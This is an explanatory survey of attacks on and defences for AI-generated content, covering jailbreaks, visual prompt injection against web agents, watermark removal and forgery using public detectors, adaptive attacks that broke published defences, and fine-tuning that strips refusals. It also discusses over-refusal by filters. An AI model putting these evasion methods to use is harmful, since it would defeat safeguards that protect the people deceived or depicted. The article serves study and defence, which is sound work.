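# Attacking and defending AI-generated content: the technical problems and the breakthroughs sought

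## What is attacked, what is defended and how success is measured

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video. They can also produce instructions for a crime, a sexual image of a real person or a recording of a speech that nobody gave, and even their harmless output can pass for human work. A content attack is an attempt to make a generative model produce harmful content, to hide or fake the origin of content, or to use content to deceive people or models. A content defence is any technique that prevents, blocks, marks, traces or detects such content. The subject draws on computer security, where attacks are analysed by the attacker's knowledge and resources, and on trust and safety, the work online platforms do to keep harmful material and abusive users off their services.

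Whether content is harmful and whether a machine made it are separate questions. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports more than 200 AI-made commercials in the 2026 US midterm campaign, where no federal rule governs their use. *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026) reports a McGill University study that found at least 293 social media accounts using deepfakes (synthetic media that imitate real people) to spread divisive political content. A perfect detector of AI-made content would flag both a campaign's own cartoon and a deepfake that uses someone's face without permission, but it would not show which was harmful.

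### A fake video from request to circulation

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees are welcome even if they commit rape. The video was fabricated, apparently with AI, according to *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a September 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation at Facebook's owner, Meta. A video like this passes several points where somebody could stop or mark it.

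The developer chooses what the model learns from and what it refuses before anyone types a request. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a video generator, describes how the company filtered explicit and other harmful material out of the training data. (OpenAI notes that Sora has been unavailable since April 2026, but the card covers the whole chain of defences.) An attacker can avoid these early defences by choosing another model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that fairly light retraining weakens or removes its refusals. Running a downloaded model also avoids the provider's terms of service and usage logs, so no company has a record of who made the video.

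At a hosted service, the request next passes through a filter, a separate classifier that reads a model's input or output and can block it. At launch, Sora 2 did not offer text-to-video generation of public figures, and it blocked all generation of real people who had not consented through a likeness feature. A filter has to recognise public figures to protect them, so a councillor is probably harder to protect than a president. Attackers usually respond with a jailbreak, an input written to make a model produce what its developer has trained it to refuse.

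If the request gets through, another filter can inspect the finished video. OpenAI's filter scanned frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. This works for gore or nudity, but a calm clip of a politician talking contains neither. The clip is harmful because she never said the words, and no classifier can determine that from the pixels. OpenAI concedes that some deceptive content depends on context and is hard for classifiers to catch.

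The provider can also mark what it delivers. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content, readable with a key or a matching detector. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file; C2PA is the main open standard. Sora 2 attached C2PA metadata and put a visible moving watermark on downloads. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that taking a screenshot or re-saving a file discards the metadata. By contrast, SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google developed and OpenAI also uses, is in the pixels or the sound itself. An attacker therefore has to attempt removal, which means changing the content so that the detector no longer finds the watermark, while keeping the content useful.

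Once the video is on a platform, detection is the only defense left. It is quick if the video still carries a mark. Lead Stories' fact check *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public checking tool found a SynthID watermark in a clip circulating on X, which tied the clip to OpenAI's generators. Without a mark, the platform has to rely on forensic detection, which uses only the content itself, or on human judgment. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which participants identified AI-generated images correctly only 62% of the time.

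In the councillor's case the clues were visible, since the speech did not quite match her face. She and another user reported the video. Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, and no human looked at it even after both users appealed, while the album containing it drew more than 5,000 views. When the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and needed no AI label. The Board overturned that decision on grounds of hate speech, and a majority held that the video would otherwise have deserved a "High Risk AI" label. In another 2026 decision, the Board found that the company's labels depend on users disclosing their use of AI or on escalation to Meta's policy staff, and that neither method can handle the volume of content. Better forensic software would have made little difference in the councillor's case unless something had triggered its use.

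### Three aims

Some attackers want the harmful content itself, such as instructions for a weapon, and succeed as soon as the model delivers it. Only defences that act before or during generation help against them, because a watermark does not hinder an attacker who never publishes the result.

Other attackers target the evidence of where content came from and may leave the content itself unchanged. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's image watermark, their main objectives are removal and forgery. Forgery means placing a provider's watermark or signature on content that the provider's model did not make. *WMCopier* (2025), which presents a forgery attack, notes that an illegal image bearing a company's mark looks like that company's product, so the company faces the reputational and legal damage. Forgery could also discredit genuine content. If someone added an AI watermark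 to a real recording of a politician's misconduct, the politician could claim that the recording was AI-generated.

The councillor's video is meant to deceive, and attackers now try to deceive software as well as people. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker can plant text on a web page that an AI agent browsing the page mistakes for an instruction. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents with pop-up windows whose visible wording conceals a malicious purpose. A person can make such a pop-up without AI and word it inoffensively, so neither a watermark detector nor a hate speech filter would catch it.

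### What the attacker knows

The weakest attacker has no access to the defence and works from samples. *WMCopier* assumes a forger who does not know the watermarking scheme, cannot run its detector and cannot mark images of their own, but collects marked images from public galleries or requests them from the generator. The attack also assumes the provider does not change its scheme in the meantime.

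An attacker who can query a detector learns more than one who cannot. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish systems that return only a final answer from systems that also return the scores behind it. Scores help the attacker because they show whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same. But the verdict alone can be enough. *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (2023) found that an attacker who sees only "AI-generated" or "non-AI-generated" needed just dozens of queries to evade a detector with a small change to the image. The watermarks in that test are more than three years old, so the number is a poor guide to current ones, but each answer still gives the attacker a little information about the boundary between the two verdicts.

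That principle has mattered more since October 2026, when Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in. Rijo reports that the portal recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, limits daily use and bars automated bulk checking. OpenAI also runs a public checker and offers the same check to developers through an API. Fact-checkers need such tools, but anyone trying to remove a mark can also use them to test whether the attempt worked. Daily limits make such testing harder but do not prevent it.

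The strongest attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each change to the input shifts the output. *SynthID-Image* describes removal as particularly easy against openly released models. For its own closed system, the stated goal is only to make attacks through queries too expensive to run at scale. An attack is also much easier if the attacker has a secret key, or the same image with and without its watermark.

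### True and false positives

Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items, so a single accuracy figure is of little use. The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated or harmful items that a detector or filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-made or harmless items that it wrongly flags. A filter's false positives are a form of over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing harmless requests. OpenAI reported that Sora 2's safeguards against forbidden political persuasion blocked 95.5% of unsafe test outputs and 1.3% of harmless ones.

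Neither rate tells a moderator how far to trust a flag. That depends on the base rate, the share of AI-made items among everything checked. Take 10,000 videos of which 100 are AI-made, and a detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 99 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 real videos, which is another 99. Half of its 198 flags are wrong. If *b* is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

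share of flags that are right = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

With the true positive rate held at 99%, the formula gives:

| AI-made items per 10,000 | Flags that are right, at 1% FPR | Flags that are right, at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 99% |
| 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |

A detector that looks excellent on a test set split evenly between real and fake can therefore be wrong about ten of every eleven files it flags on a platform where fakes are rare. For this reason, *SynthID-Image* concentrates on false positive rates far below 1%. According to Rijo, Google says people make a million verification requests a day. If all of those files were unmarked, a 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false flags daily.

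A watermark detector's true positive rate counts only content that was originally watermarked. If half of all fakes come from generators that add no watermark, a detector that finds 99% of watermarks finds about half of the fakes. Google therefore warns on its portal that a "not detected" result does not entirely rule out AI.

The choice of denominator can change the result of a comparison. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts written to provoke violations. In standard mode, 685 of the 3,112 images the model made broke policy, and the filters on prompts and images together caught 658 of those, or 96.1%. In "thinking" mode the filters caught only 87.5% of violating images, but a much smaller share of images broke policy, 464 out of 6,944, because the model turned many harmful requests into harmless pictures. Violating images that escaped both filters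 made up practically the same share of all images in both modes, 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode.

A success rate per attempt still understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.87% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 80 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. Providers suspend accounts and some requests fail every time, but attackers also learn from failures what to change.

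### Testing against an attacker who adapts

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Published tests often use weaker attacks. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions observe that researchers commonly reuse a fixed set of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, or run a general-purpose attack algorithm with little compute and without adjusting it to the defence. A defence can pass such a test by blocking the familiar examples while its underlying weakness remains.

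One team re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used the model's internals, some used reinforcement learning or automated search, and some came from more than 500 people in an online competition. The automated attacks try candidates, score the results and revise. The original papers reported attack success near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that emphasise the user's real task had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive search raised that rate above 95%.

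Arguably, few real attackers have the computing power that the researchers assumed. They assumed so much because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their result refutes the original claims of robustness, but the defences may still be useful against casual attackers. The result also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed from one defence to the next. A successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that a defence is secure, since the testers may have run out of time or ideas.

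The web-agent benchmark of November 2026 compares attackers who adapt to the defence with attackers who don't. A non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up and landing page. An adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the page after each response. The difference in their success measures how much feedback from the defended agent helps an attacker. In a third setting, the attacker never queries the target and reuses pages optimised against a different agent. This tests whether many attackers could use pages that one person developed.

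### What practitioners and auditors report

Test results don't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining in practice. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) asked 43 trust and safety experts about this in five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism. Participants in all five thought that generative AI helps both sides.

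AI lets attackers produce more content, faster, with less skill, and in languages they do not speak. A scammer who once messaged a handful of people can now oversee many chatbots from a dashboard. Victims no longer have to be famous, since one online photo is enough to target someone. One participant raised the "liar's dividend", in which a guilty person dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake because the public knows how convincing fakes are. That person could cite a detector's false positive as evidence.

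The experts hoped AI would help defenders sort huge volumes of material, moderate languages for which platforms have very few staff, trace scam networks and spare moderators the worst images. A child-safety expert said that the workload sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. The evidence for the two sides is uneven, because participants described attacks they had already seen, while many of the defensive uses were still only possibilities. One exercise asked participants to write optimistic stories set two years ahead.

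The balance also varied by field. Child-safety organisations match uploads against stored fingerprints, which are short codes computed from known images, but a generator can produce endless new images that are not on any list. Scam specialists expected their existing arms race to continue. Election specialists expected a more modest effect, because false and low-quality information had already overwhelmed them. Kelley and colleagues add that guardrails can hamper defenders, because a model that avoids every topic involving children is no use to the people who protect them and may push those people towards open-weight models. The study is better evidence of the mechanisms than of who is ahead, because it had only one group per field, all the groups met at Google offices, and the research team was largely from Google. The last workshop also took place almost two years ago.

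The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (December 2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse and that defences need continuous development and significant resources. The briefing mentions researchers who said they had circumvented a new system's safeguards a day after its release, and an academic estimate that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract passwords or money, by more than 95%. Countermeasures include further training on human feedback, filters on requests and separate models that look for attacks. Developers have to pay to maintain these defences, but the GAO notes that their incentives mainly reward better performance.

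## What governments and research bodies want solved

Much of the pressure to improve content defences comes from governments, because the market does little to reward better ones. Some governments have published lists of open research problems. The EU and China have gone further and made it a legal duty to mark AI-generated content, although several of the listed problems are still unsolved.

### The international research agenda

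The broadest list is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). The Network, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI, renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Australia and Canada led work on the agenda, and France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Commission also support it. The United States hosted the Network's first meeting in November 2024 but is not among the supporters. The agenda does not bind the members, who set their own priorities.

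According to the agenda, no single current technique reliably protects people from unidentified AI-generated content, and researchers and companies disagree about how well particular techniques work. Attackers can defeat even the strongest watermarks, though marking content may still reduce harm from unsophisticated attackers. The agenda covers four areas: safeguards built into models, the evaluation of techniques that show where content came from, the social effects of synthetic content and of those techniques, and new technical approaches.

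The central problem for safeguards is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on new examples to suit it to a particular job. Even harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Closed models are vulnerable as well as open-weight ones, because some companies let customers fine-tune models they cannot download. The Network wants benchmarks to measure the damage and a way to verify that nobody has secretly removed a model's safeguards.

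Models that accept several media at once can be given inputs that are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a picture of a bank's letterhead and a request for a short letter in the same style asking a customer to call a number could together produce a fraudulent letter. A filter that checks the picture and the words separately would miss this. The agenda also calls for more independent research on preventing sexual images of people who have not consented, since well-resourced companies do much of the existing work. One method is concept erasing, in which developers retrain a model to suppress sexual output while trying to preserve the quality of its other images.

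The Network wants watermark benchmarks that cover removal, tampering and forgery in images, audio, video and text. It also asks how a watermark should reflect edits to a marked picture, which a removal test would not answer. Robust watermarks can also reduce privacy by letting others track a file, and any personal information in the mark, without the consent of the person concerned.

Text is harder to watermark. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, existing text watermarks do not survive translation, so anyone with a free translation tool can remove one, deliberately or by accident. Early research also found that detectors that don't rely on watermarks are more likely to flag English essays as AI-generated when second-language learners wrote them.

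The agenda therefore includes detection that uses signals beyond the content, such as a user's activity, the network of accounts around it and patterns that recur across sources. Such signals might have triggered a human review in the Scottish councillor's case. But platforms hold most of the data, so outside researchers would find it hard to build or check such a detector. It could also flag real content as fake, because a suspicious account can post a genuine video.

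The remaining questions are about people. Researchers know little about how users interpret labels, whether labels deepen existing digital divides, or how much someone can edit a real photograph with AI before it should count as AI-generated. The agenda is a good guide to what is missing, but it does not rank the problems or set success rates or deadlines, so a funder could not use it to decide when to stop paying for the work.

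### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Violators face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). According to the European Commission, providers outside the EU are also covered if the output is used inside it.

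A separate ban, which also took effect on 2 December, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. Unlike Article 50(2), which concerns only where content came from, this ban concerns harmful content.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a provider that marks its output but gives people no means of detecting the mark does not comply. The guidelines do not require marks on source code, very short outputs such as captions, or messages that pass only between machines, so a deceptive message from one AI agent to another needs no mark as long as no person sees it.

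Providers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out what a provider should build and test. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote it, and the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, accepted it as adequate in July. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026), including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image company Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and must convince the authorities that its own methods are adequate.

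Signatories must apply two layers of marking to images, audio, video and text inside a file that can carry metadata, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. One layer is signed metadata, such as C2PA, and the other is an invisible watermark. Providers may also use fingerprints and logs of past output, but they cannot rely on these alone.

Free-form text, such as text copied from a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. It requires one on text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that a watermark may be less reliable in a passage this short than in a very long text, and they let providers restrict the text detector to verified experts such as journalists and researchers. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has explained how it will mark Claude's text.

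Other detectors must be free, and open to the public wherever people may encounter the content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if detection is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups get free access with no limit on volume. Exempting so many institutions is hard to reconcile with the rate limits the Code encourages to hinder attackers. An attacker who stole one university's login could query the detector without limit.

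### Requirements without thresholds

Commitment 3 of the Code explains the four requirements, and it attaches no numerical pass mark to any of them:

- **Effectiveness** means that people can obtain a detection result and understand it. The Code states that this has no quantitative metric, and suggests that providers may test it on panels of users.
- **Reliability** means accuracy on content that nobody has altered. Providers must measure error rates on their own marked output and on other material, and show how accuracy varies with length, size and subject.
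- **Robustness** means keeping that accuracy after ordinary processing or deliberate attack.
- **Interoperability** means that people can detect AI-generated content whichever company's marking technique it carries.

The robustness requirement is the most demanding. Marks should survive ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, filming a screen, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Providers must also assess malicious copying, removal and regeneration, in which an attacker has another model redraw or rewrite the content. Bontcheva and colleagues thus treat translation as ordinary processing, less than a year after the Network reported that text watermarks do not survive it. The requirement is compatible with that finding only because the Code requires robustness "to the extent technically feasible", so a provider whose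 text watermark fails after translation may still comply if no other provider's does better.

Under another clause, providers assess their marking techniques together rather than one at a time, which could inflate the results. Suppose a watermark detector finds 70% of cropped images, but 90% of the test images still carry their metadata. If the two marks fail independently, the combined system finds 97%, missing only the 3% of images that have lost both. On a platform that strips all metadata, it would find 70%. The combined figure is informative only if the provider also reports how much metadata survived in the test.

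For now, the provider largely decides whether 70% is good enough. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry practice, and market surveillance authorities can review the results. This is understandable without an agreed test, but two companies could report equally good figures after applying very different attacks. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, notes that common EU standards for marking and detailed rules on interoperable detection were still in preparation on 2 December, the day the transition period ended.

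The Code does set a deadline for interoperability. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a common way to route queries to the right detector, a public signpost in each file that names the detector to use, a shared detection service, or something equivalent. With a signpost, a fact-checker would not have to try every company's tool, but an attacker would also learn which watermark to attack. The Code requires safeguards against such misuse but does not specify them.

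Forensic detection is optional. Bontcheva and colleagues record that, when the Code appeared, it was "not deemed mature enough" to satisfy the legal requirements. That judgment is reasonable, because forensic detection has to work on content from generators that were not used to develop it. But the requirements include no numbers, so developers of forensic software cannot tell how much they need to improve it.

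### China's plans and labelling rules

Chinese advisers had used the language of attack and defence several years earlier. In *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu and Wang (2021) drew on a consulting project that the Chinese Academy of Engineering began in March 2019. They proposed a national test range for content attack and defence, a large simulated network where teams could stage attacks, reproduce them, and check whether security products stopped them. A second facility would simulate society, using real data to model how public opinion responds to a campaign and to the government's countermeasures.

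The test range addresses a gap, because researchers could use it to compare defences under the same attacks. The social simulator is more troubling, because a system that predicts how to counter a hostile campaign could also help a government run one. Zhu and Wang define content security as both protecting information and making sure it meets political, legal and moral requirements. A filter that blocks political criticism could count as a success under that definition but as over-refusal elsewhere.

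The paper set China the goals of achieving "key breakthroughs" in content attack and defence by 2025, reaching a world-class level by 2035, and leading the world by 2050. The first deadline has passed, but Zhu and Wang did not define a breakthrough, so nobody can show whether China met the first goal. The results they cite are also hard to judge. For example, they report an accuracy above 97% for one system that recognises illegal content, but give no false positive rate.

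Government research calls were more concrete. China's science ministry offered 255 million yuan (about $40 million at the time) for 15 projects on cyberspace security governance in *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2021年度项目申报指南* (2021). Online harms and content governance formed one of the call's four directions. The draft call for the following year, *“十四五”国家重点研发计划“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南(征求意见稿)*, set performance thresholds for individual topics. For one topic, on models that several parties train jointly, a defence had to detect more than 98% of attacks while reducing the model's accuracy by no more than 5%. That topic is not AI-generated content, but the format would suit it, because a team cannot pass by building a defence that ruins the product.

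China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on content that could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and tell viewers that an item is AI-generated if it has a hidden label, possibly AI-generated if the user declares it to be, or suspected of being AI-generated if there are other traces.

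The EU Code requires more of the company that makes the content, which must add a watermark and provide a public detector, and only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. China requires more of the platform that spreads the content, so people may see a warning even if they never thought to check. However, the strongest warning depends on metadata, which a screenshot removes. Neither set of rules gives a minimum detection rate, although China's security standard for generative AI services sets numerical pass marks for refusals.

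### Work in the United States

In November 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4). The report, which imposes no obligations, surveys provenance tracking, watermarking, detection and ways to prevent sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. It concludes that no single technique is sufficient.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, concentrated on forensic detection. Its Media Forensics programme, begun in 2016, developed automated checks for manipulated images and video. Its successor, Semantic Forensics, looked for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face, and divided the work into detecting a fake, attributing it to a source and judging whether its purpose was malicious. The last task is closest to what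 moderators need, because most AI-made content is harmless. In March 2024 DARPA said the resulting technology was ready for commercial use. Two years later the EU Code judged forensic detection less favourably. The two judgments are compatible if DARPA was thinking of trained analysts, who can weigh a doubtful result against other evidence, while the EU needed something that works for the general public.

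### Goals that a test could settle

Most of these demands can be restated as measurable goals. The goals below combine problems from the Network's agenda with requirements from the EU Code, and each includes the resources a defence needs or the effort an attack takes, where that matters.

| Goal | What a test should report |
|---|---|
| Safeguards survive fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered before and after retraining, for a stated amount of data and computing power |
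| Safeguards work across media | Harmful outputs from combinations of harmless-looking inputs, and refusals of truly harmless combinations |
| Text watermarks survive translation and paraphrase | True positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, by language and length |
| Watermarks resist removal and forgery | Success rate of adaptive attacks, with the number of queries, the cost and the loss of quality |
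| One check finds any provider's mark | Share of marked files identified, across all participating providers |
| Forensic detection works on unfamiliar generators | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower, with separate figures for groups such as second-language writers |
| Signals beyond the content improve detection | Change in both error rates when a platform adds account data, at realistic base rates |
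| People understand the result | Share of users who draw the right conclusion, including from "no mark found" |

The 0.1% figure, which is in neither the Network's agenda nor the EU Code, reflects the base-rate problem. On a platform where fakes are rare, a 1% false-positive rate would make most flags wrong. A newsroom that examines twenty suspicious videos a week could tolerate more errors than a platform that labels millions of posts automatically. Regulators would do better to set a threshold for each use than to look for one number that defines a solved problem.

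Even perfect measurement would not settle some disagreements. Richer metadata, for example, makes content easier to trace but reduces its creator's privacy. What counts as AI-generated is also unsettled. The EU exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the input, while the Network still lists the line between real and AI-generated as an open question. A detector's error rate on retouched photographs is not meaningful until someone decides which of them count as AI-generated.

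The largest omission concerns open-weight models. The EU Code encourages developers to build watermarking into the model, but for open-source releases its rule against tampering with metadata requires only a notice in the documentation. Anyone who runs the model can ignore that notice and can often switch off the watermark too. The Network's fine-tuning problem covers how such models lose their refusals, but neither document specifies how long a watermark should withstand someone who controls the model that produces it.

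## Preventing harmful content inside the model

When somebody downloads an open-weight model, any separate filter stays on the company's servers, so the model carries only the protections in its own weights. Developers can build in these protections in three main ways. They can remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. They can train the model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in place but makes the model less likely to use it. They can also erase a concept from a finished image model, so that it no longer produces that concept when asked. Any of these methods can appear effective at release, but fine-tuning may later remove much of the protection.

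### Sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent

Prevention matters most for sexual images of children and intimate images of people who have not consented, because a label saying "AI-generated" does little to help the person shown. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and works to remove it, identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that the number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, and that 65% of the 2025 videos were in the most severe category.

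Analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. This is almost three times the 2025 rate. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. These figures cover only what one organisation found, so they depend partly on where its analysts looked and exclude images that people make and keep to themselves.

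Children are also reporting more sexual images that they believe somebody has faked. A British removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may come from ordinary editing software.

Adults are targets too. In late December 2025, users of the image-editing feature in Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Grok is a hosted service, so keeping the weights private did not prevent this. For open-weight models, the same paper identifies fine-tuned derivatives, not the original releases, as a major source of misuse. A protection that fine-tuning removes would therefore fail to prevent much of this misuse.

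Child-safety groups, including Thorn and All Tech Is Human, have drawn up "safety by design" recommendations for AI developers. One is to keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. An image model can combine things it has only seen separately, so removing known abuse images is not enough. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and many other companies have pledged to follow the recommendations. The commitments also cover safeguards at release and action against the spread of abuse material. The IWF wants binding rules as well. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the UK has already made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to generate abuse material.

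Outsiders cannot easily check whether the pledges work, because a direct test would mean trying to produce illegal images. Researchers use harmless stand-ins instead. Creţu and colleagues tested for "a child wearing glasses", with glasses standing in for sexual content. Their results show whether a model can combine a filtered concept with another one, but not how often any commercial model would produce abuse imagery.

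### Removing material from the training data

To filter a training set, the developer uses a classifier to flag unwanted items, deletes them, and trains a new model on the rest. Testers then measure how often the model produces the unwanted content, especially under prompts written to provoke it, and whether its ordinary output has become worse.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) recounts that LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images used to train early image models, contained images of child sexual abuse. Cleaned versions followed, but the widely used Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already been trained on an earlier one. According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), many older models trained without careful filtering are still easy to obtain, so better filtering protects only later models.

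Until recently nobody had isolated the effect of the data, because companies keep their datasets private and change many things at once. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model on datasets that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. Each model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to draw out unsafe content.

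A model trained on a set with 9.6% unsafe images produced 26.4% unsafe output, and one trained with no unsafe images still produced 16.6%. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to more unsafe output in a training set of one million than in a set of eight million. On harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe pictures, so ordinary users would not notice the difference. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

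The remaining 16.6% is the more important finding. Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the clean dataset using only images that four classifiers all accepted, and the figure fell only to 13.6%. They attribute most of the remainder to the model's ability to combine individually safe parts into unsafe scenes. Replacing the prompt-interpreting component with one trained for safety reduced the figure to 9.6%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the four classifiers' results differed by roughly a factor of two on the same pictures, although they ranked the main models in the same order.

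The team then fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive photographs that all four classifiers had classified as safe. Unsafe output from the cleanest model rose by 8.7 percentage points to 25.3%, more than the unfiltered model had produced before fine-tuning. The cleanest model still produced less unsafe output than the others, but its lead over the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. Some of the rise may come from better image quality, since classifiers recognise violence more easily in more realistic pictures.

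Filtering images of children out of training data, as the safety-by-design recommendations propose, has another problem. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in image datasets. The best found 94% of them, so it would miss millions in a dataset of billions. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children in one test set. Models trained on the filtered data could still produce the stand-in image after a few more attempts than usual, and fine-tuning removed most of that added difficulty, even when the filtering had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also made the models worse at generating related subjects, such as playgrounds.

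### Where filtering lasts longer

Results for text are much more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, then a small classifier to select which of those to delete. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and so skipped the classifier, which kept the computing power for the whole process below 1% of what training required. A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

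The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on harmless questions about the filtered topics, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but showed no loss on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with protections added after training. Earlier attacks had typically undone those protections within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly disabled one of the leading alternatives to filtering.

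O'Brien and colleagues caution against reading too much into the figure of 10,000 steps, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle is getting good training material, since the harmless research dataset and tests they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding a second protection helped with this, but no combination of protections withstood fine-tuning together with dangerous documents supplied in the prompt.

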